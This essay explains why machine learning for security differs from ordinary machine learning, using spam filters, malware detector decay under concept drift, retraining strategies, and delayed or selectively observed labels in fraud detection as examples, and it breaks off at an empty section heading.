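# Why machine learning for security differs from ordinary machine learning: changing data, reacting opponents and the limits of automated decisions

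## What a security classifier does and what ordinary machine learning assumes

A security classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to classes, usually "malicious" and "benign". Email providers use classifiers to detect spam, banks to detect card fraud, and companies to detect intruders on their networks. The same general machine learning methods are used to recognise handwriting and recommend books. Security is harder because attacks are usually a small share of all activity, the true status of past cases is often unknown, the data change, and some of the people whose behaviour the program classifies are trying to evade it.

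### One email through a spam filter

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, published the complete recipe for an early statistical spam filter, which he had trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. His program splits every message, headers included, into words and word-like fragments and counts how often each occurs in the two collections. These words are the filter's features, the measurable properties of a case from which a classifier works. If a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G legitimate ones, the program estimates the probability that a message containing it is spam as

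p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Graham included the 2 to count every legitimate occurrence twice, because he thought that for most users losing a real message was an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. He also kept all estimates between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigned 0.4, which leans slightly towards legitimate, to words that were not in the training data.

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie farthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

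P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

One spam in Graham's collection contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a spam probability of 0.99. It also contained "shortest" and "mandatory", at about 0.05, and "sorry", at 0.08. The filter combined the probabilities of all fifteen words into a score of 0.9027 for the message. Graham had set his threshold, the score above which the system acts, at 0.9, so the filter barely caught this spam. If "valuable" (0.82) had been neutral, the score would have been about 0.67 and the message would have reached the inbox. Such close calls were unusual in his mail because few scores fell in the middle of the range.

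Current filters use many more features. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists the sender's network address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users do with their mail. Filters also now respond in more graded ways. Microsoft gives messages a "spam confidence level", where 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means high-confidence spam. By default both go to the junk folder, though an organisation can quarantine them instead. Microsoft always quarantines high-confidence phishing, and the recipient cannot release it.

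### Counting the errors

Before he tried statistics, Graham spent about six months writing rules. A rule is a condition written by a person that triggers a fixed response, and one of the simplest flags every message that contains the word "click". He found that this caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. For 4,000 messages of each kind, those rates give the following counts:

| | Actually spam | Actually legitimate |
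|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,188 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 812 | 3,952 |

Four measures come out of such a table, and they apply to rules and classifiers alike:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the system flags: 3,188 / (3,188 + 812), or 79.7%.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags: 48 / (48 + 3,952), or 1.2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks: 3,188 / (3,188 + 48), or 98.5%.
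- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and here comes to 0.88.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks, because it uses both columns of the table, while recall and the false positive rate each use only one. The 98.5% precision holds for mail that is half spam, and would fall if spam were rarer.

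On his own mail, Graham's statistical filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and produced no false positives. Any such result depends on the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with scores of 0.99 and 0.51, where a threshold of 0.5 flags both and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. Raising the threshold generally lowers both false positives and recall, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is an even worse measure when attacks are rare. Google points out that if 1% of cases are positive, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

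### What counts as an attack

The same type of classifier can do quite different jobs. The definitions of spam, phishing and malware below follow *Why Machine Learning and Security?*, a chapter in an O'Reilly textbook for practitioners.

| Task | What the classifier scores | What counts as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | A message | Unsolicited bulk mail; a message that impersonates someone reputable to obtain private information |
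| Malware detection | A file or program | Software designed to cause harm or gain unauthorised access |
| Network intrusion detection | A connection or a series of them | Scanning for weak points, guessing passwords, flooding a server, taking data out |
| Payment fraud detection | A transaction | A payment that the owner of the card or account did not authorise |
| Platform abuse detection | An account, a post or a login | Fake accounts, takeovers of real ones, posts that break the platform's rules |
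| Detecting misuse of AI models | A request or a conversation | An attempt to get help with something harmful that the provider forbids |

The entries in the right-hand column are less clear-cut than they look. Newsletters that some recipients want and others resent are borderline spam. Microsoft gives them a separate complaint score, and each organisation can set its own threshold. A payment can also look identical whether the cardholder or a thief made it.

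### The assumptions of ordinary supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples. The standard way to test it is to shuffle the examples, train the model on most of them and measure its performance on the rest. Developers treat the result as a forecast of performance in use, but the forecast's accuracy depends on several assumptions.

The most basic assumption is that training cases and future cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Network data badly violate independence. Researchers usually work with flows, which are summary records of connections, and one attack can generate thousands of flows that closely resemble each other. Shuffling then puts near-copies of the same attack into both the training and test data. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of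 Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect on scores for CIC-IDS2017, a widely used public dataset of simulated traffic. With a random 70/30 split, the best classifiers for separating attacks from benign traffic reached an F1 of 0.997. When Campos instead held out whole attack campaigns, approximated in part by the day on which they ran, so that no flow from a test campaign appeared in training, the best F1 fell to 0.596. Some held-out days also contained attack tools absent from the training data, so the drop reflects both the loss of near-copies and the difficulty of unfamiliar tools.

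The assumption that data are identically distributed fails when the environment changes. Campos trained classifiers on the 2017 dataset and tested them on its 2018 successor, which has similar attacks on a different network. Recall ranged from 24% to 68% depending on the algorithm. A change over time, either in the data or in how features relate to labels, is called concept drift.

Ordinary supervised learning also assumes reliable labels. The correct label for a photograph of a dog doesn't change, and almost anyone can check it. Establishing whether a given connection was part of a break-in may take an expert hours, and the dataset's makers can get it wrong. When Campos repeated the held-out test on a version of CIC-IDS2017 with corrected labels and flow boundaries, the best F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.949. Errors in the original data had made the classifiers look worse than they were on the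 held-out test, while random splitting of the same data had made their results look almost perfect.

Learning also requires each class to be reasonably common, because a program cannot learn much from a handful of examples. In UNSW-NB15, another public dataset, 174 of roughly 2.5 million flows belong to worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In Campos's held-out test, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, averaged 99.3% recall over two classes when it only had to separate attacks from benign traffic. When it also had to name the type of attack, its average recall over ten classes was 38.2%. Campos attributes the failures largely to the extreme imbalance between classes.

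Ordinary machine learning also assumes that errors are tolerable, meaning that somebody can easily correct or ignore them, and that what the model classifies does not change in response to it. The letters on a scanned page do not change shape when a better text reader comes out, but spammers change their messages in response to filters. Graham recognized this at the outset and wrote that anyone proposing a filter must say how well it would hold up against spammers who knew exactly how it worked.

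### Sommer and Paxson's argument

The best-known argument that security breaks too many of these assumptions is *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010), which concerns network intrusion detection. Researchers had worked since the 1980s on anomaly detection, which learns a profile of normal activity and raises an alarm when activity departs from it. Dorothy Denning introduced the idea in 1987 with a system that kept a profile of each user's login frequency, password failures and use of computing resources, and dozens of published methods followed. Yet Sommer and Paxson found "hardly any" machine learning in the intrusion detection systems that organisations ran. Instead, they found Snort, which matches traffic against hand-written signatures of known attacks. They attributed this to a fundamental difference between finding attacks and the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded.

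In presenting the paper they grouped the differences under five heads:

1. Anomaly detection looks for outliers, and its errors are expensive. A false alarm costs an analyst's time and a miss may cost a break-in.
2. Results are hard to interpret. An alarm reports that something is unusual, which leaves open whether it is an attack that matters here (the semantic gap).
3. Evaluation is hard, because there is little sound evidence on whether a system works.
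4. Training data are hard to get.
5. Attackers may deliberately mislead the system.

An online shop's product recommender can learn from a record of what millions of customers bought, and a poor suggestion does the shop little harm. A text recognition program can train on many specimens of every letter, and a spelling checker or human proofreader catches many of its errors. Both programs choose among classes for which they have plenty of examples, while an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and treats anything that doesn't fit as abnormal.

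That step is the closed-world assumption in the paper's title. It takes examples of one class and presumes that everything else falls outside it. Sommer and Paxson accepted that this can work if the model of the known class is very precise or if mistakes have minor consequences. Neither condition holds for networks. Normal traffic is so varied that no finite sample covers it, and averaging over longer periods does not smooth it out. They illustrated this with a 1989 measurement of office network traffic, in which the number of packets fluctuates in much the same way whether counted per hundredth of a second or per hundred seconds. A detector therefore treats a harmless event missing from its training data the same way as an attack.

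From this they concluded that machine learning should be better at finding variants of known attacks than at finding new kinds. Learning works best with many examples of every class it must tell apart, and defenders can supply examples of known attacks but, by definition, not of novel ones. The conclusion conflicts with the main selling point of anomaly detection, its promise to find attacks nobody has seen before.

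The reasoning seems right to me as far as it goes, but "variant" hides a difficulty.

Two attacks that people classify as the same type may look very different in the features a classifier uses. Campos treated password guessing against two services as one attack type, training on the attacks against one service and holding out the attacks against the other. On the original CIC-IDS2017 data, the classifier that had to name attack types labelled 0.5% of the held-out flows correctly. Faulty data probably explain part of that result, since results on the corrected version were much better overall. Still, a defender cannot assume that a classifier will recognise a familiar attack carried out with another tool.

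Sommer and Paxson qualified their claim by counting spam detection among the successes of machine learning, alongside text recognition and product recommendation, and by treating the differences between security and other fields as matters of degree. Spammers react to filters and change their messages, which violates both the i.i.d. assumption and the assumption of indifferent subjects. A filter can still keep relearning, because spam is plentiful (the O'Reilly chapter cites an estimate of 85% of all email), users label it every day by pressing a button, and a missed message annoys the user for only a second. An intrusion detector has few confirmed attacks to learn from, and each one it misses does far more harm. "Fundamentally different" is therefore too strong for security as a whole, though it describes the search for novel network attacks quite well.

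### Deployment since 2010

Email filtering has come to rely more on machine learning. Google now says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and reports in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a large language model trained on such material blocks 20% more spam than before. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT.

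The change has been slower inside company networks. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) says rules are still the predominant approach and cites a study in which only 10% of the participating security operations centres, the teams that watch for and respond to attacks, used monitoring tools based on AI or machine learning. Campos likewise finds that Snort and similar signature systems are still common in 2026. However, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) note in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* that some centres already use AI to detect and classify anomalies. They interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had experience with large language models. Most valued these models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis.

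## Data that keep arriving and keep changing

An email filter, a fraud detector and an intrusion detector all work on a data stream, a sequence of cases that arrives over time and has no fixed end. The classifier has to decide about each case as it comes in, but its developers can train it only on earlier cases. This is a problem because later cases often don't resemble earlier ones. *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them* (Bursztein and Oliveira, 2019) reports that Gmail was blocking more than 100 million phishing emails a day, and that 68% of those were variations never seen before.

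Bursztein and Oliveira did not define a variation, so a message with one altered link may count as new in that figure. The figure also covers only blocked emails, all of which the filter recognised. Messages can therefore change very quickly without making a classifier useless. The damage depends on what is changing.

### Three kinds of change

Let x stand for the features of a case and y for its true class. At any time t the stream has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of features and class. Under concept drift this distribution changes over time, in one or more of three ways:

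- The inputs, P(x), can change while the right label for any given x stays the same. When a new version of Android adds functions that apps can call, the makers of an old trojan may rebuild it to use them. It is still the same trojan, but some of its features occur in no training example.
- The class proportions, P(y), can change. Suppose a certain set of permissions occurs in 30% of malicious apps and 2% of benign ones. If 10% of all apps are malicious, an app with those permissions is malicious with probability 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.018), or 63%. If the malicious share falls to 2%, the probability falls to 23%.
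- The relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), can change. Suppose that at first almost nothing but spyware asks for permission to read incoming text messages, and that banking apps then start to ask for it so that they can pick up login codes. An app with exactly the features that used to indicate spyware is now probably harmless.

These changes overlap. In the permissions example, the malicious and benign apps stayed the same, but their proportions changed, which altered P(y | x) and reversed the best decision about the same app. Papers also use the same terms differently. *FARM* (2026) uses "label drift" for the arrival of a new malware family (a group of closely related malicious programs), while other researchers use it for a change in class proportions.

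Drift also varies in pace. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. In sudden drift, a new distribution replaces the old one at once. In gradual drift, new kinds of cases make up a growing share of the stream, and in incremental drift the cases themselves change in small steps. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, which is a reason to keep old training data.

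### How cross-validation lets a model learn from the future

Developers often test models with k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the examples, divide them into k equal parts, and test on each part once, using a model trained on the others. This gives a fair estimate of performance for a fixed collection of photographs, but when data arrive over time, it can mean training a model on examples from 2018 and testing it on examples from 2015.

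Malware families make the effect large. Suppose a family first appears in October 2016 and the dataset holds 500 variants of it. In ten-fold cross-validation, each test on about 50 of these variants uses a model trained on the other 450. A detector in real use would have had no examples of the family when the first variants appeared. Near-copies caused a similar problem in Campos's network flows, but removing duplicates would not be enough here, because even one distantly related variant from the future can reveal what the new family looks like.

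Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that this error was widespread in research on Android malware, including their own earlier work. They re-ran published detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. One was Drebin, which adds up learned weights for an app's permissions, function calls, network addresses and similar features. Its F1 score was 0.91 under ten-fold cross-validation, but 0.58 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016.

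Their framework sets three constraints on a fair test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the benign and the malicious examples must come from the same stretch of time.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its estimated share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

The second constraint is meant to keep a classifier from learning to tell an app's age. If the malware in a dataset is older than the benign apps, a classifier can separate the two by looking for functions that Android introduced in between. Breaking this constraint can raise or lower the classifier's score. In the 2018 study, mismatched periods raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. In *TESSERACT*, an extended study under the same title by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), mismatched periods lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30.

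The third constraint matters because F1 depends on precision, which changes with the share of malicious apps in the test data. Kan and colleagues trained one version of Drebin on data that were 90% malware and tested it in time order. Its F1 was 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when they removed benign apps until 90% were malicious.

### A score for performance over time

Once the test data are in time order, a single F1 for the whole period hides whether the classifier failed at once or slowly. TESSERACT therefore computes F1 separately for each month and summarises the results as the area under time (AUT). If m₁, m₂, …, m_N are the scores for N successive months, then

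AUT = [ (m₁ + m₂)/2 + (m₂ + m₃)/2 + … + (m_{N−1} + m_N)/2 ] / (N − 1)

AUT is the area under the curve of a detector's scores over time, calculated with the trapezoid rule and divided by the length of the period so that a perfect classifier gets 1. Suppose a detector has monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. They add up to 2.10, and dividing by the 3 intervals between months gives an AUT of 0.70.

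A detector that improved from 0.5 to 0.9 through the same values would also get 0.70, so AUT does not show whether performance rose or fell. Kan and colleagues therefore also compute AUT over shorter windows.

### How far detectors decay

The extended study covers 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, with about 10% malware in each month. Drebin's F1 score was 0.85 under ten-fold cross-validation, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. The F1 score of DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

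Drebin's AUT over the 48 test months was 0.50. Year by year it was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, and in the last three months it was only 0.14. Most of the early decline came from missed malware, while precision held up for two years before it also dropped. DeepDrebin, a neural network, did somewhat better in the second year, but its AUT over all four years was 0.49, about the same as Drebin's.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.47 has more than one cause. In cross-validation, each model trained on nine tenths of the five years' apps, roughly 233,000. The time-ordered model trained only on the 58,000 or so from 2014, and then went four years without an update. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the apps seen so far, with their labels, its AUT rose to 0.79, fairly close to its cross-validated score. Much of the gap therefore reflects the limited training data and the lack of updates.

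In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the record to twelve years with a dataset of 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. Of these apps, 369,906 are malicious. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never retrained them. They held out the last month of each of those years to test the classifiers on data close in time to the training data. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

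| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The starting score is slightly too high because the test month, December 2013, is older than all the training data from 2014, which breaks TESSERACT's first constraint. But the drop to 0.595, which is based on more than 66,000 malicious apps, is far too large for this to explain.

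The figures for 2018–2025 are less reliable. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, but they found only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025, against more than 44,000 benign apps in each year. On the 2025 data, a detector that caught all the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign apps would get an F1 of about 0.09. The average gives every year the same weight, so the scarcity of recent malware pulls it down even if the classifier works well. The share of malware missed is the better measure because it does not depend on class proportions in this way, though its value for 2025 is also based on at most 23 apps.

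### Retraining on a schedule

The simplest response to drift is to retrain at fixed intervals, whether or not anything seems to have changed. Monthly retraining raised AUT from 0.50 to 0.79 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.82 for DeepDrebin, but it required labels for all 201,490 apps in the test period. In active learning, experts label only a selection of the new samples. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that labelling 10% came close to full retraining on both Android and Windows data.

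Retraining can be worthwhile even when a detector appears to be working well. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained LightGBM on the first three months of BODMAS, a timestamped collection of Windows programs, and tested it on each of the following months. The model's ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, never fell below 0.9986.

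ROC-AUC, however, measures only how well the scores rank files, while a working detector acts on a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of benign files. In two of the later months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%, up to about six times the planned rate. Over the same period, malware families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of the malware from these families, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% for families it had trained on.

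With monthly retraining, the false positive rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19% in every month but one, and recall in the last two months was 99.5% instead of 96.2%. An organisation that monitored only ROC-AUC would have missed both problems. The number of alerts at the working threshold would have been a better warning, and it can be counted without labels.

### Retraining when a monitor detects drift

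If the data change little for months, scheduled retraining wastes computing time and expert labels. The alternative is to retrain only when a monitor detects drift. The most direct monitor tracks the classifier's error rate, but in malware detection the true labels usually arrive too late for this to work. Most proposals therefore compare the features of new samples with those of older ones, which requires no labels.

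Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared the two approaches on 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. They put each family's samples in date order and cut them into batches of 50. Their best monitor uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of one batch. It then works as follows:

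1. Compute the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it.
2. Apply the same boundary to the next batch and compute the ratio again.
3. If the ratio has changed by more than a set amount, report drift, retrain the classifier and draw a new boundary around the new batch.
4. Otherwise keep both the boundary and the classifier, and go on to the next batch.

A small neural network trained once, on the first batch, reached an average accuracy of 82.5%. Retraining it on every batch raised its accuracy to 96.7%. Retraining it only after an alarm gave 94.9%, with about 65% fewer retrainings than retraining on every batch.

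These accuracies are probably higher than a real detector would achieve. The classifier had to tell one malware family from another and never saw a benign app. The researchers chose its settings by their results on the test data, and they describe the outcome as an upper bound. Each retrained model also had labelled examples from the same batch they tested it on. The comparison between the strategies is more informative than the accuracies, because every strategy had the same advantages.

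A monitor of this type compares only inputs, so however it is tuned, it can detect a change in P(x) but not a change in P(y | x). If banking apps start to request the same permissions as spyware while the overall mix of features stays about the same, P(y | x) changes and the monitor raises no alarm. It also raises false alarms, for example when a new Android version changes many features at once without making the classifier's decisions worse.

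An alarm can also come before there are enough examples to learn from. *FARM* handles this by first adapting to a new malware family from a few examples, then fully retraining only after it has collected at least 100. That threshold was chosen by experiment, as a compromise between reacting early and avoiding learning from a small, unrepresentative sample.

### Checking a new model before release

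Even a correct alarm does not show that the retrained model is better than the one in use. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied when to install a retrained model for network intrusion detection. They used three public datasets to build streams of traffic that changed gradually from one set of recorded conditions to another. They compared three policies: never update, always install the retrained model, or install it only if it does at least as well as the current one on 32 freshly labelled flows. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of benign traffic correctly passed.

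The first results strongly supported checking new models before installing them. On ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, always installing the new model lowered balanced accuracy by 1.64 points compared with never updating. With the check, updating raised it by 0.79 points.

The new models had two disadvantages, though. They used the feature scaling computed for the old model, and they were trained on 512 examples per class, while the old model was trained on 2,000. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues computed separate scaling for each new model, always installing the new model beat never updating, by 7.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points on the three datasets.

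When the traffic was not changing, updating with the smaller training sets still did harm, lowering the score by up to 1.7 points. With 2,000 examples per class, this loss disappeared and the check brought no benefit on average. In all thirteen replays of real traffic in its original order, always installing the new model did at least as well overall as never updating.

Validation before release therefore seems most useful soon after a change, when the new model has been trained on few examples. A check on 32 flows can catch little more than bad failures. With 16 flows of each class, classifying one flow differently changes balanced accuracy by about 3 points, more than most of the average differences in the study. In one set of 30 simulated streams with the handicapped models, the median loss on ToN-IoT from always updating was 2.4 points, but seven streams lost more than ten. For a network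 detector, it may be worth labelling 32 flows to prevent losses that large, even if the average stays the same.

### Is drift special to security?

One can object that these problems are not unique to security. Data change for any model that stays in use for long. An online shop's recommender, for example, has to handle new products and new tastes. The definition of concept drift does not refer to attackers, and retraining works the same way whatever caused the drift.

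Some of the malware evidence supports the objection. Haque and colleagues attribute drift partly to Android updates and changes in developers' habits, although they consider adaptation by malware writers the most significant cause. Kan and colleagues found much weaker drift outside Android. On EMBER, a collection of Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, a detector trained on three months of data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and on a collection of PDF files the AUT was 0.97. They suggest that Windows and PDF malware changes more slowly because Windows changes more slowly than Android and the PDF format hardly changes. If they are right, the speed of platform change explains a good part of the difference, since attackers are presumably no less motivated on Windows.

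Differences between the datasets complicate this comparison. The PDF data span only 14 weeks of 2012, which may be too short for drift to appear. EMBER counts a file as malware only if at least 40 antivirus programs flag it, where the Android studies required four. This probably favours malware that is easy to recognise, and so could understate drift. EMBER may also overstate drift, because its 2018 data deliberately include harder malware and the detector's F1 dropped at just that point. The BODMAS results suggest that Windows drift is mild on average but concentrated in new families, which defenders most need to catch.

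A classifier's performance can also recover after it has decayed. In the LAMDA tests, classifiers trained on 2013 and 2014 did better on the malware of 2019 to 2022 than on that of 2018. In the extended TESSERACT study, Drebin's AUT was 0.31 in one quarter of 2017 and 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, before it collapsed again. Evidently, either old patterns return or the mix of families in the collection shifts back towards familiar ones. Such recoveries would not occur if attackers were steadily moving away from everything a detector had learned. But nobody was using these research models to block the malware of 2019, so its writers had no reason to evade them in particular.

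A stronger reply to the objection is that the change in LAMDA mostly affected malware. The share of malware missed rose from about 2% to 64%, while the share of benign apps wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. If Android updates were the main cause, one might expect more mistakes about benign apps as well. Haque and colleagues think that benign apps behave more consistently over time. Malware also turns over quickly. Of the 1,380 families they counted, only ten appear in every year of the dataset up to 2024.

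Even this evidence is inconclusive, because a classifier that treats whatever it doesn't recognise as benign would make the same pattern of errors after any kind of change. The datasets show that malware detectors become less accurate over time, sometimes much less accurate, and that regular retraining recovers much of the loss. But they record when an app appeared and what it contained, not why its author changed it, so they cannot show how much of the decline comes from attackers responding to detection. That response is what would make drift in security different from drift in a bookshop's sales.

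## Labels that come late, are wrong or never come

Retraining a classifier to keep up with drift requires labels for the new cases. Labels can come late, as when a bank learns that a payment was fraudulent only after the cardholder disputes it weeks later. They can also be wrong or unstable. Antivirus programs, for example, disagree about the same file and revise their verdicts. Some labels never come, because once a bank blocks a payment, nothing that happens afterwards shows whether it was fraud. Researchers call labels selective when the system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

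### Delayed labels

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues drew attention to how labels reach a working fraud detector in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015). They gave a fuller account in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), based on an industrial partner's system. Each day a classifier ranks the payments, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards, which gives the bank a few labels right away. The bank counts any other payment as genuine once a set period has passed without a complaint from the cardholder.

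The investigators' labels are recent but cover almost only suspicious payments, while the delayed labels cover all payments but may be out of date. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on each source and averaged their fraud probabilities. They tested this on more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the other labels took a week to arrive. The averaged classifier found more fraudulent cards among those 100 than a single classifier trained on both sets of labels together. The classifier trained only on investigators' labels also found more than the single combined one, but it was the worst at ranking all payments, presumably because it had seen so few ordinary ones.

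A week is a realistic label delay for card fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that one real system blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days.

In malware detection, ignoring the delay in labels can inflate test results. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file. They retrained a detector every week and tested it on later programs. At a 0.5% false positive rate, recall was 72% when they trained on the antivirus verdicts available at the time and 91% when they trained on verdicts collected months later. A fair test therefore needs both the training examples and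 their labels to be older than the test cases.

### Wrong and unstable labels

Of the programs that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five antivirus detections between the first and last scan, and only 0.25% lost five or more. Early verdicts are thus much more likely to miss malware than to flag a harmless program. Miller and colleagues counted a program as malicious if at least four of 32 antivirus products flagged it, and they rescanned doubtful programs at least eight months after collection ended.

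Any such vote threshold is a convention. The Android studies described earlier also required four detections, while EMBER required 40. *Maat* (2020) describes a loan calculator app that one dataset lists as malicious, although it shares its name, description and code with an app the researchers had stored as benign. That dataset's rule requires only one detection, so both apps would count as malicious under it.

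Some studies drop the doubtful cases. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) advise against removing them from test data in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, because a detector in use will have to judge them too. Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of 900 clear-cut files and 70% of 100 doubtful ones. Its error rate is 3.9% on all 1,000 files but 1% if the researchers drop the doubtful ones. Arp and colleagues recommend waiting until labels are stable, but a working detector would then have to be trained on older data.

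Fraud labels can also be wrong mostly in one direction, because a missed fraud that nobody disputes enters the training data as genuine. How often this happens is hard to measure in real records, but the truth is known in a simulation. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a simulated delivery company warned 659 couriers in the first half of a year and deactivated 203 of them. Of those 203, 199 were thieves, but so were 254 of the 456 it never deactivated. The AI model GPT-6 Astra trained classifiers on this history, also counting as thieves any couriers with a confirmed theft case. The classifiers reached a ROC-AUC of 0.932 on later data labelled the same way, so the score measures how well they predicted the company's past decisions, which had missed many thieves. The model's instructions had recommended these labels.

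### How blocking removes the evidence

Selective labels cause a different error, which more waiting cannot fix. Suppose an online shop blocks any order that its classifier gives more than a 30% chance of being fraudulent, and that these are the true monthly figures for gift cards:

| Gift-card orders | Number | Fraudulent | Classifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From new accounts | 400 | 180 (45%) | Block |
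| From established accounts | 600 | 12 (2%) | Allow |

Suppose also that 1% of new accounts' orders for other goods are fraudulent. The shop now retrains the classifier only on orders it let through. In these data, the fraud rate is 2% for gift card orders and 1% for orders from new accounts, and no order combines the two features. A model that weighs each feature separately will probably estimate a fraud rate of a few per cent for orders that have both. The shop then allows all 400 such orders the next month and loses money on 180 of them. Once those labels arrive, the classifier learns to block these orders again, and the cycle can repeat.

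The shop could instead count every blocked order as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes how this puts false labels in the training data if some blocked cases were legitimate, which affects later models. Here, 220 of the 400 fraud labels would be wrong. If the thieves then went elsewhere and the true fraud rate among blocked orders fell to 5%, the training data would still show 100%, and the shop would turn away 380 honest customers a month without finding out.

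### Letting a random sample through

The standard remedy is to exempt a small random share of cases from blocking. If the shop lets through 5% of the 400 orders, it gets 20 labels, about nine of them fraud. When it retrains the model, it gives each of these orders a weight of 20, so that they represent all 400. If the true fraud rate fell to 5%, only about one of the 20 would be fraudulent, and the shop would have a reason to stop blocking.

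Nine frauds a month at €200 each cost €1,800. The resulting estimate is rough, because with 20 orders the 95% margin of error around 45% is about 22 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many orders and costs about €7,200.

If an expert can establish the truth without waiting for the outcome, an organisation can get labels by using the expert's time instead of suffering losses first. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) notes that insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims and can therefore learn the wrong pattern of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to their estimated chance of being fraudulent. Most of the effort still goes to suspicious claims, but less suspicious ones can also be chosen.

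Statistical correction without such randomness can make a classifier worse, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found when they gave each investigated payment a weight inversely related to its chance of selection. The payments most likely to be fraud were also the most likely to be selected, so they received the least weight. The same kind of correction worked when payments were selected at random from those above €500. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also doubted that investigators would agree to check payments that were probably genuine, since each such check leaves a riskier payment unexamined.

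Random checks still leave the problem of delay. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old labels alone cannot bound the current error rate of automatic decisions. Today's evidence is compatible with every recent unlabelled decision being right and with every one being wrong. An organisation must therefore assume a limit on how fast the error rate can rise. Deng's method estimates an upper bound from past random checks, then adds the assumed rate of change multiplied by the average age of the checks:

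estimated upper bound + (assumed change per day × average age in days) ≤ permitted error rate

For example, the checks might give an upper bound of 0.6%, with an assumed change of 0.01 percentage points a day and a limit of 1%. If the checks are 30 days old on average, the total is 0.9% and automation can go ahead. At 60 days, the total is 1.2% and the cases go to human reviewers.

Deng simulated such checks on three financial datasets, assuming no change at all. The method automated 67% to 84% of decisions, but reviewers still had to examine 24% to 46% of cases, including those checked at random. Too few checks delayed automation, while too many eventually increased the total workload.

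### Spending a labelling budget

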